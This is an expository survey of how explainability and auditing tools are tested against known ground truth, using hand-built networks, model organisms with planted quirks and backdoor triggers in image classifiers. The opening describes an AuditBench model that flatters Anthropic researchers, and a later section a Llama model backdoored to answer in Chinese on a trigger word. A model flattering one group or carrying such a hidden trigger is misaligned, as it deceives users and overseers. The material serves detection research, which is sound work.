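One of the AuditBench models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaves normally with everyone else. A tool that makes the model write the user's messages helped to find this, because it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With it, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that look inside the network helped. The users' claims were left over from the training conversations, and a behaviour that arose in some other way might not leave such a clue.

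Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found leftovers of this kind in many model organisms. They studied 33, based on seven models. For each, they fed the fine-tuned model and the original the same unrelated web text, subtracted one model's internal activations from the other's, and averaged the difference over the first few tokens. They then translated the difference into words, or added it to the model's activations while it wrote. One model had learned to prefer cats by training only on sequences of numbers. Its difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and when they added it to the activations, the model included a "cozy cat coffee" in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

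With this information, an investigating agent did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times as well at identifying the details. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, since all the training examples shared one theme. When they removed the difference from the activations, the model got worse on the training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* provides similar evidence, isolating planted behaviours in AuditBench by keeping only the main direction in which fine-tuning changed each weight matrix.

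A behaviour could also be easy to find simply because it is strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, with about a billion parameters each, to show one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and, to control for strength, adjusted each one so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

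In their most realistic method, they added the quirk to the data for a training stage that the original model had also gone through, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also made 96 more models by distillation, training each new model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk. An activation oracle led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average for the directly trained models, 10.8% for the realistic ones and 16.3% for the models distilled from trained ones. Otherwise, the rankings of the training methods varied with the quirk, the tool and the original model. Mixing in unrelated data, which had worked for Minder and colleagues, lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made no real difference in four.

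So a tool's success on a typical model organism probably overstates how well it would do on a behaviour that arose in ordinary training. The evidence is indirect, because the realistic models also had a planted quirk. A tool that translates activations into words was one exception, doing comparatively well on the realistic model that preferred Italian food. A direct comparison would need models whose undesired behaviour arose by itself and is fully known. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in several different ways, including distilled ones, and reporting how often each model shows its quirk.

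## Networks built by hand to match the data

A planted feature shows what a network could use, but a trained network may compute something else. Assigning labels at random partly solves this problem, because an accurate network must then use something inside the planted region. It doesn't show which part of the region the network uses, or whether anything outside the region helps.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network trained on two pictures. One shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top-left edge. The other shows a circle in the centre and another at the lower-right edge. The trained network classified both pictures correctly. It was also always right when given only the edge shapes, but no better than chance when given only the central ones. An experimenter who counted both shapes as ground truth would have penalised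 an attribution map that correctly left out the central shape.

This test does not prove Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the network completely ignored the central shape. Let $e$ (edge) and $c$ (centre) be $+1$ for one class, $-1$ for the other and 0 if the shape is missing, and suppose a network picks the class by the sign of $e + 0.5c + 0.7$. It classifies full pictures and edge shapes alone correctly. On central shapes alone, the sum is 1.2 or 0.2, so it always picks the same class and scores 50%, although it does use the centre. Testing a trained network on parts of its input therefore leaves some doubt about what it computes, which Zhang and colleagues remove by setting the weights themselves.

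### A network that counts colours

Their main network finds the most common colour in a picture, apart from the background. Each picture has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). On average, half of the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, take the background colour.

The basic component recognises a single whole number:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

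$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

The first function is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 only if $x$ equals $N$. For $N = 127$, an input of 127 is greater than 126 but not greater than 127, which gives $1 - 0 = 1$. An input of 128 is greater than both, which gives $1 - 1 = 0$.

Three of these components make a colour detector. For orange, with the RGB value (255, 127, 0), the detector is

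$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r) + I_{127}(g) + I_{0}(b) - 2\big)$$

Each detector outputs 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers add up each detector's outputs over the whole image, and a softmax turns the totals into class probabilities.

Because every weight is known, the role of every pixel is also known. The ground truth is $+1$ for pixels of the winning colour, $-1$ for pixels of the other patch colours, and 0 for the background.

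Even for a hand-built network, the ground truth depends on which output is being explained. Suppose the three leading colours have 10, 9 and 5 pixels, and ignore the fourth. The winner's probability is 73%. One more pixel of the second colour lowers it to 50%, while one more pixel of the third lowers it only to 72%. The equal scores of $-1$ are therefore right for the pixel counts but not for the probability, which several of the tested explainers use.

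Zhang and colleagues imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs by adding channels that respond to any colour except those of the background and patches. They connect these channels at random to the counting layers, so a black pixel disturbs the counts even though a person can barely distinguish black from the background.

### Where the explainers failed

Zhang and colleagues grade each map by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and use 0.5 as the pass mark. A fail shows that the explainer isn't reliable on every network of this kind, but a pass is little evidence of how well it works on other networks.

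Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline and passed with the true background colour. Part of the difference comes from its formula, which multiplies each pixel's score by $x_i - x'_i$. This factor is zero for every background pixel if the baseline has the same colour as the background. The right baseline therefore supplies information about which pixels are irrelevant, and nobody has that information for an ordinary photograph. Occlusion, which covers one small window at a time and records the change in output, depended on the baseline in the same way.

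LIME's result depended on how it segmented the image. It failed with one standard algorithm, narrowly passed with another, and did best with Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP that passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM passed an easier test, which left out the opposing pixels and blurred the ground truth to allow for coarse maps.

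### Removal tests on colours the network has not seen

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check tests that remove or insert pixels. They ranked eight explainers by F1 score and compared this ranking with those from Deletion, Insertion and Sensitivity-N. Insertion adds pixels to a blank picture. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output follows the attributions. All three tests used black as the replacement colour.

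The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The paper's appendix also lists the rankings, but correlations calculated from them differ from those the paper reports, so the table includes both.

| Test | Unseen colours disturb the network, as reported | Same, from the listed rankings | No disturbance, as reported | Same, from the listed rankings |
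| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Both versions support the conclusion that removal tests are less reliable when the replacement colour is new to the network. The individual figures are not very reliable, because eight explainers are few for a rank correlation and the two conditions use different F1 scores, one counting only supporting pixels and the other counting all relevant pixels.

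### Features that only cancel noise

The background in these pictures is irrelevant because Zhang and colleagues built the network to ignore it. A trained network may perform better by using a feature that doesn't itself predict the label. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, helps the model cancel noise in another feature.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example. Let $z$ be the label, either $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\eta$ be noise that has nothing to do with it. One feature measures the label plus the noise, and the other measures only the noise:

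$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The classifier $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label exactly. If the noise is also $+1$ or $-1$, decided by a coin toss, there are four equally likely cases. The last two columns show the credit that integrated gradients or Shapley averaging assigns with a baseline of 0.

| Label $z$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f = x_1 - x_2$ | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
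| +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

A classifier can only guess using $x_2$ alone. It can be right 75% of the time using $x_1$ alone, because $x_1 = 0$ occurs with both labels, and 100% of the time using both.

Since only $x_1$ contains the label, it serves as the planted region. Attr%, the share of the attribution inside the region, is 2/3 in the first and last rows and 0 in the other two. The average is 1/3, while random scores would average about 1/2. The attributions describe the formula correctly, but they do worse than chance on a test that counts any attribution outside the planted region as an error.

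*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example from medicine. A blood marker may reveal a disease but have a different normal level in men and women, even if the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.

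They built the same structure into 8-by-8-pixel images. The class signal was in the two left corners, and a noise pattern covered the two upper corners. The upper-right corner therefore had no information about the class, but a linear classifier could use it to remove the noise from the upper-left one. Many explainers, including LIME and SHAP, highlighted the upper-right corner in their averaged maps.

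Wilming and colleagues count this as an error because they accept a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that explanations must meet this requirement when people use them to check a model against expert knowledge or to make scientific discoveries. They also point out that removal tests give explainers higher scores for marking suppressors as important, since removing $x_2$ makes the classifier less accurate.

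But that loss of accuracy is also a reason to include $x_2$ in the explanation. If the sensor behind $x_2$ broke and always returned 0, the classifier's accuracy would fall to 75%, and an engineer would need to know that the model depended on that sensor. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) distinguish explanations that are true to the model from those that are true to the data. They recommend the first kind for explaining why a model refused a loan, and the second for finding which genes influence the response to a drug. Faithfulness concerns the model, so a faithful explanation of $x_1 - x_2$ has to include $x_2$.

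For people who want the other kind, the Pattern method scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the table above, this gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear models by taking local weights from a method such as LIME and computing the covariance over similar training examples. This kind of explainer should pass the test that integrated gradients failed, but it would not alert the engineer to the sensor.

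### A dimmed circle and its surroundings

Some of the artefacts that Zhou and colleagues planted in bird photographs could have the same structure. One darkens a circle in the middle of the photograph. Suppose it lowers the brightness by 0.2, and the photographs also differ in overall brightness.

| Photograph | Surroundings | Centre | Surroundings minus centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bright, with dimming | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
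| Bright, without dimming | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Darker, with dimming | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Darker, without dimming | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A centre brightness of 0.6 occurs both with and without dimming, so a network that measures average brightness has to compare the centre with its surroundings to be right every time. The surroundings lie outside the planted region and, with random labels, can't be used by themselves to predict the label. But they are half of the comparison, so a gradient-based explainer would be right to give them half of the attribution.

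The blur artefact leaves a central circle sharp and blurs everything outside it. A network can distinguish it from an out-of-focus photograph by the sharpness of the centre. The centre is then the suppressor, and a test that compares the attribution map with the blurred area would count attribution in the centre as an error.

If a network recognises an artefact by its contrast with the surroundings, its explanation should therefore not be required to have an Attr% close to 1. Some of the attribution that SHAP put outside the planted regions may have been correct, but how much is unknown, because the networks may not have compared the artefacts with their surroundings. For instance, the dimming was strongest in the middle of the circle, so a network could also recognise it by the change in brightness within the circle. A tester could check this by brightening or darkening only the surroundings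 and seeing whether the prediction changes. Watermarks are less of a problem, because most of the background they stand out from is also inside the planted region.

### Unit tests for explainers

Software engineers write unit tests, each of which checks one small part of a program. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, apply the idea to explainers. They pair artificial datasets with small hand-built networks, each of which shows one kind of behaviour:

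- **Weighted sum.** The output is a sum of the features with fixed weights.
- **Cancelling pair.** One feature switches off the effect of another. A normal temperature, for example, is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug against fever.
- **Interacting pair.** One feature changes the weight of another.
- **Meaningful zero.** A value of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would.
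- **Logical AND.** The output is true only if all the inputs are true.

For most of these networks, a feature's ground truth is the change in output when that feature is set to zero. The table gives the mean squared error of each explainer's attributions, so lower is better. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by trying random orders of the features.

| Explainer | Weighted sum | Cancelling pair | Interacting pair | Meaningful zero | AND |
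| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

Some of these failures occur because gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so a feature with the value zero never gets credit. In the cancelling pair, the gradients inside the network drop to zero, so both gradient methods give neither feature any credit.

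The errors for the interacting pair are harder to interpret. Suppose a feature $x$ has a weight of 1 if $c = 0$ and 3 if $c = 1$. At $x = 1$ and $c = 1$, the output is 3. Lee and colleagues set $x$ to zero first, which removes the whole output, so $x$ gets 3 and $c$ gets 0. Shapley values average over both orders, which gives $x$ 2 and $c$ 1. Both are reasonable ways to divide the credit, and knowing every weight in the network does not settle which is right, but the test counts the second as an error.

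One test revealed a fault in the widely used Captum library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its value for a baseline input. In the test's hand-built network, some features add the same amount to every class score, so they can't affect the class probabilities and should get no attribution. DeepLIFT should pass this test easily, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9 because it applied a correction to the probabilities instead of to the scores before the softmax. Applying the correction to the scores reduced the error to zero. On a trained network, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so the fault would have been easy to miss.

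### Measuring importance by intervention

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* keeps trained networks and measures what they use. It starts from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The combination of parts determines the class. The importance of part $S_j$ is the drop in the network's output when that part is missing:

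$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

The training data include birds with missing parts, so these pictures mostly resemble images the network was trained on. The ground truth stays valid even when the network predicts the wrong class, because it describes the network and not the label.

The framework extends this method to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds and to time series that record the distance from the bird's centre to each point on its outline. It also includes tabular data with three numerical features. The table below shows how closely the explainers matched the ground truth, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

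| Data | Network's F1 score | Best explainer | Worst explainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silhouettes | 0.89 | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Time series | 0.63 | RISE, 0.522 | Kernel SHAP, 0.007 |
| Tables | 0.98 | Gradient, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

RISE covers random parts of the input many times and averages the results. The ranking of methods for silhouettes depends on the measure. When measured by whether relevant pixels outrank randomly chosen ones, LIME scored 0.93 and the gradient methods scored about 0.5, as a random map would.

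The gradient's near-perfect score on tabular data follows almost directly from how an intervention is defined. For these data, an intervention lowers a feature by a single step of 0.01 instead of removing it, and the resulting change in output is roughly the gradient multiplied by 0.01. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP score lower because they instead measure the difference from a baseline of zero.

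The ground truth for the birds has a similar limitation because it is also a removal-based attribution, although with better-chosen pieces than an explainer usually has. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network to recognise a bird, both get a score of zero, for the same reason that removal tests fail on the OR function. Every pixel in a part also gets the same score, so an explainer that correctly highlights only the tip of a wing loses points.

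### What certainty costs

Hand-built networks are smaller and simpler than deployed ones. One network in AttributionLab has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as the small image classifier that Zhang and colleagues compare it with. They built no transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A hand-built detector also reacts to one exact colour, a task that a trained network usually spreads over many neurons.

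This difference can change the results. On the hand-built network with the cancelling pair, integrated gradients had about three times the error of Shapley sampling. On networks trained for the same task, the errors were almost equal, at 0.060 and 0.068. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over several neurons, so that fewer gradients vanish. The trained networks also made some mistakes, so their function was slightly different. Even so, someone choosing an explainer for a trained network by its score on the hand-built one could have rejected integrated gradients for a weakness that had little effect on the trained network.

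For language models, Lee and colleagues had to use fine-tuning instead of setting the weights by hand. They trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". One version still solved about half of a set of school maths problems, like the original model. On this version, no explainer scored above 0.08 for the attribution it gave to the planted word. A second version, trained more aggressively to respond to the word, solved only 8% of the problems. On this version, an explainer that removes one word at a time scored 1.00.

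## Trigger patterns planted in training images

Triggers, unlike hand-built networks, provide ground truth for trained image classifiers of ordinary size. A trigger is a planted pattern that makes a network output one fixed class, the target class, whenever the pattern is present. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) gives the example of a yellow square whose target class is "tench", a kind of fish. The network recognises a harvester in a photograph, but outputs "tench" when the yellow square is added to the corner.

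To plant a trigger, the experimenter stamps the pattern on a small share of the training images, changes their labels to the target class, and leaves the other images alone. A stamped image $x'$ combines the clean image $x$ with the pattern $\Delta$:

$$x' = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the pixels that the trigger replaces and 0 for all the others.

Trigger patterns combine the two ways of making ground truth, dataset modification and adversarial perturbation. Planting a trigger modifies the dataset, since the network learns it from altered images and labels. The test works like an adversarial perturbation, in that the experimenter stamps the trigger onto an image and the trained network's prediction flips. The clean and stamped copies differ only in the stamped pixels, so those pixels caused the flip. The experimenter chooses the trigger pattern before training, whereas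 an optimiser chooses which pixels to change in an adversarial perturbation.

In training, a trigger appears on images from outside the target class that have been relabeled as that class, so the label contradicts the rest of the picture. A network that has learned this must predict the target class from the trigger even when everything else in the image indicates another class. The hospital tags that Adebayo and colleagues planted could also switch a prediction, but in training they appeared only on images that already belonged to the target class, so the tag and the rest of the picture supported the same label.

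### Restoring the clean pixels

Lin and colleagues planted triggers in 36 ImageNet classifiers of three architectures (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet). Half of the networks had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the lower-right corner or at random. The other half had eight triggers each, which differed in colour, shape or texture, and each trigger had its own target class. A single trigger switched 82% to 100% of the stamped images to the target class, depending on the network. With eight triggers, the rate ranged from 36% to 99%. Lin and colleagues tested the explainers only on stamped images that had switched.

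The seven explainers were gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion and feature ablation. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, which keeps only what both highlight. Occlusion slides a window over the image, and feature ablation divides the image into a fixed grid and alters one cell at a time.

To score a map, Lin and colleagues run an edge detector on it and draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the edges. They compare this rectangle with the trigger's true region in three ways. The first is intersection over union (IOU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, as in Rattenberry's X-ray tests.

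The other two scores use the clean copy of the image. Lin and colleagues replace the pixels inside the detected region with the original ones, which gives a recovered image $\hat{x}$. The recovering rate is the share of recovered images that the network classifies correctly. The recovering difference is the share of pixels that still differ from the original:

$$\mathrm{RD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_0}{\|x_i\|_0}$$

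Here $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that aren't zero. A low recovering difference is good.

Take an image of 20 by 20 pixels with a trigger of 4 by 4, and suppose that the network classified the clean image correctly, that none of the clean pixels are zero, and that the trigger changed all 16 pixels it covers. Three explainers might produce these regions:

| Detected region | IOU | Trigger pixels left | Recovering difference | Correct class recovered? |
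| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 pixels, all inside the trigger | 0.75 | 4 | 0.01 | Depends on the network |
| 64 pixels, including the whole trigger | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The whole image | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The recovering rate and the recovering difference do not penalise an explainer for highlighting too large a region. An explainer that always highlighted the entire image would get a perfect score on both, and only the intersection over union would show the problem.

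The next table averages the results of Lin and colleagues over the 18 networks of each kind.

| Explainer | One trigger, IOU | One trigger, recovering rate | Eight triggers, IOU | Eight triggers, recovering rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
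| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover a whole trigger. Its recovering rates support this for small triggers. On the networks with one trigger, LIME's average rate was 0.94 for squares 20 pixels wide and 0.67 for squares 60 pixels wide. LIME seldom missed the trigger, but it often marked much more of the image as well, so its overlap with the trigger was mediocre. On the networks with eight triggers, only Grad-CAM had lower overlap. On ResNet-50 with differently shaped triggers in the corner, LIME had a recovering rate of 1.00 but an IOU of 0.17. If its rectangle contained the whole trigger, the rectangle was about six times as large as the trigger.

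The position of the trigger mattered a lot for some methods. For a 60-pixel trigger on ResNet-50, occlusion had a recovering rate of 0.92 when the trigger was in the corner and 0.15 when it was placed randomly. Lin and colleagues attribute this to occlusion's fixed window positions, which don't line up with a randomly placed trigger. The recovering rates for randomly placed shapes are less reliable than the rest. They are all multiples of a quarter on VGG-16 and of a seventh on ResNet-50, so they probably come from only four and seven images.

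### Different scoring, different winner

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, object to three details of this procedure. Lin and colleagues took absolute values for only some explainers. They used a fixed brightness threshold to pick out highlighted pixels, although the same threshold selects a much larger share of some maps than of others. They also drew a rectangle around the highlighted pixels instead of using the pixels themselves, so one stray highlight could stretch the rectangle across the image.

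Ya and colleagues take the absolute values of every explainer's scores, select the $M$ highest-scoring pixels, where $M$ is the number of pixels in the trigger, and calculate the IOU directly from these pixels. They compare the two procedures on small networks trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), with two trigger patterns in two kinds of position. The table shows each explainer's average rank, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

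| Explainer | CIFAR-10, original scoring | CIFAR-10, corrected scoring | GTSRB, original scoring | GTSRB, corrected scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency | 5.25 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 | 4.50 | 3.75 | 5.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
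| LIME | 6.25 | 1.00 | 6.50 | 1.25 |

LIME went from last or joint last place to first without any change to the networks or the method. Its IOU for one CIFAR-10 trigger rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Ya and colleagues say the threshold had the largest effect.

The corrected ranking also has problems. LIME scores whole segments, and a sharp-edged square can easily become a segment by itself, so some of LIME's success may come from the segmentation algorithm, which does not use the network. Selecting exactly $M$ pixels also relies on the size of the trigger, which nobody would know for an ordinary photograph. Finally, the corrected scores for gradient saliency and guided backpropagation match to three decimal places in every comparison that Ya and colleagues list. The two methods usually produce visibly different maps, so the code may contain an error.

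### Four criteria for a benchmark

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, begin with four requirements for any test of explainers:

- The test does not change the model it is meant to examine (functional mapping invariance).
- The test images resemble the data the model was trained on (input distribution invariance).
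- There is a right answer to check the attributions against (attribution verifiability).
- The score changes when the attributions change (metric sensitivity).

Removal tests without retraining violate the second requirement, and ROAR's retraining violates the first. Pointing games and other tests based on human annotations give only part of the right answer. Yang and colleagues give their own benchmark, BackX, 3.5 points out of 4, more than any other test they compare. They concede that it doesn't fully meet the second requirement, because an image with a half-removed trigger is still slightly unusual.

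BackX uses the same idea as the recovering rate but replaces single pixels instead of a rectangle. The explainer scores the pixels of a stamped image $\tilde{x}$ for the target class. If $S$ is a mask that selects the top $k$ per cent of them, the restored image is

$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x}\odot(1-S) + x\odot S$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The selected pixels come from the clean copy $x$, and the rest stay as they were. This is milder than painting pixels black. It also limits the leaks that trouble removal tests, because the inserted pixels belong to the clean image and carry no extra information about the target class.

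Yang and colleagues then measure the share of restored images that the network still assigns to the target class, which they call the attack success rate (lower is better). Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that are selected. If $k$ equals the trigger's share of the image, recall and precision are equal, and a map gains no advantage by selecting every pixel.

The third measure, fractional logit change, uses the network's class scores before the softmax (logits). Write $f_t$ for the score of the target class and $f_y$ for the score of the true class. Two fractions describe how far the restored image has moved from the stamped copy back towards the clean one:

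$$\Delta_t = \frac{f_t(\hat{x}) - f_t(x)}{f_t(\tilde{x}) - f_t(x)}, \qquad \Delta_y = \frac{f_y(\hat{x}) - f_y(\tilde{x})}{f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde{x})}$$

With the trigger untouched, $\Delta_t$ is 1 and $\Delta_y$ is 0. With the clean image fully restored, they are 0 and 1. The measure averages $\Delta_y^2 + (1-\Delta_t)^2$ over the test images, so full restoration scores 2. Suppose a network produces these scores:

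| Image | True class | Target class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 8 | 1 |
| Stamped | 3 | 11 |
| Restored | 6 | 3 |

Then $\Delta_t = (3-1)/(11-1) = 0.2$ and $\Delta_y = (6-3)/(8-3) = 0.6$, which gives $0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0$. The explainer removed most of the trigger's effect on the target class but recovered only 60% of the score the true class had lost.

Yang and colleagues include the true class because an explainer built on adversarial perturbations might lower the target class's score without restoring the correct prediction. Squaring weakens this safeguard. If the restored image gave the true class a score of 0, even lower than with the trigger, $\Delta_y$ would be $-0.6$ and its square would be 0.36, the same as before.

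### Nine explainers on three datasets

BackX tested nine explainers on networks trained on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet. Grad-CAM and Full-Grad build on coarse maps of the network's activations. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and guided Grad-CAM use gradients at the input. The other four are integrated gradients and three variants of it that start from something other than a black image, such as training examples or adversarial versions of the input.

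The main trigger was a half-transparent watermark on 10% of the training images. It caused the networks to assign at least 99.8% of test images to the target class, and reduced their accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points. A network trained without the trigger assigned only 0.8% of watermarked CIFAR-10 images to the target class, and an even smaller share on the other two datasets. This control shows that the watermark has its effect through what the network learned, not by covering part of the object.

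The gradient and integration methods generally beat the two coarse ones. The gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while the integration methods did best on GTSRB and were more consistent across datasets. SmoothGrad and the variant based on adversarial examples were best at locating the trigger, but the latter was unstable. Multiplying Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation improved it on every dataset. All nine methods were better at lowering the target class's score than at recovering the true class.

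A second kind of trigger was invisible and different for every image. The coarse methods were more competitive on this test, mostly because the trigger was fragile. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of the test because even random attributions easily removed the trigger there.

An explainer's settings affected its result. Gradient methods did better with absolute values, as Smilkov and colleagues had also found. Grad-CAM and Full-Grad did better when they explained the class probability, while the integration methods did better when they explained the logit. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each group its own setting, which is fair if users do the same. In the final comparison, the integration methods explained logits according to the main text but probabilities according to the appendix. BackX leaves out LIME, SHAP and occlusion as unreliable and computationally demanding, so it has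 no bearing on LIME's good results elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues criticise Lin and colleagues for not guaranteeing that the trigger alone accounts for the change in prediction, and for using an area-based score, which is insensitive to individual attributions. The second criticism is fair, but the first does not clearly distinguish the two benchmarks, because in both the clean and stamped images differ only in the trigger, and the network may respond to just some of the trigger's pixels.

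Yang and colleagues found that trigger recall did not improve as they increased the watermark's opacity from barely visible to solid, although they had expected the explainers to find clearer triggers more easily. They suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the network needs little adjustment to respond to it. Another possible reason is that a network can recognise a solid trigger from a few pixels but has to combine many to detect a faint one. A correct map would then cover less of the solid trigger and score lower on recall. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that SHAP put more attribution on watermarks in a larger font, but a larger font also changes more pixels.

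### When a network learns only part of the trigger

A network may learn only part of a trigger, so any score that treats the whole trigger as the right answer may be misleading. Ya and colleagues describe an explainer whose maps highlight only a small part of the trigger. It scores poorly, but if the network learned only that part, the explainer is very good.

Lin and colleagues found the opposite case. In one of their examples, an explainer detected almost the entire trigger on AlexNet, but after they restored the detected region, the network still classified the image as the target class because the few remaining trigger pixels were enough to cause the misclassification.

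A trigger with four cells shows how the scores behave. Suppose an explainer marks only cell 1, and three networks respond to the trigger under different conditions:

| The network outputs the target class if | Correct map | IOU of the map with cell 1 | After restoring cell 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cell 1 is present | Cell 1 | 0.25 | Trigger stops working |
| all four cells are present | All four cells | 0.25 | Trigger stops working |
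| any of the four cells is present | All four cells | 0.25 | Trigger still works |

The map is correct only for the first network, but its IOU is the same for all three. In the first row, the correct map scores well when the clean pixels are restored, so the recovering rate and the attack success rate are safer than overlap when a network has learned only a fragment of the trigger. However, both measures give the same result in the second row, where the map leaves out three cells that the network needs. The third row is the OR function again, for which removal tests also fail.

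The experimenter can find out which row applies by stamping each cell alone and then all the cells but one. This is much easier than finding out which parts of a bird a network uses, because the trigger is small and its effect is easy to measure. The planted pattern would then be ground truth about the network as well as the data.

Ya and colleagues searched networks with a planted square for other patterns that activate the target class, running an optimiser 1,000 times from random starting points. Many of the patterns they found were far from the original square and had a stronger effect. The scores changed considerably when they used three of these patterns per dataset as ground truth. On CIFAR-10, LIME's IOU fell from at least 0.96 with the planted triggers to between 0.07 and 0.31.

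This shows that a ranking depends on the trigger, but is weaker evidence about what the network learned from the square. Networks trained without a planted trigger also have adversarial patterns that push them towards a class, so some of the 1,000 patterns may be unrelated to training on the square. Running the same search on a network trained without the square would help to distinguish these patterns from those the training produced. LIME may also have done worse because the new patterns didn't fit its segments.

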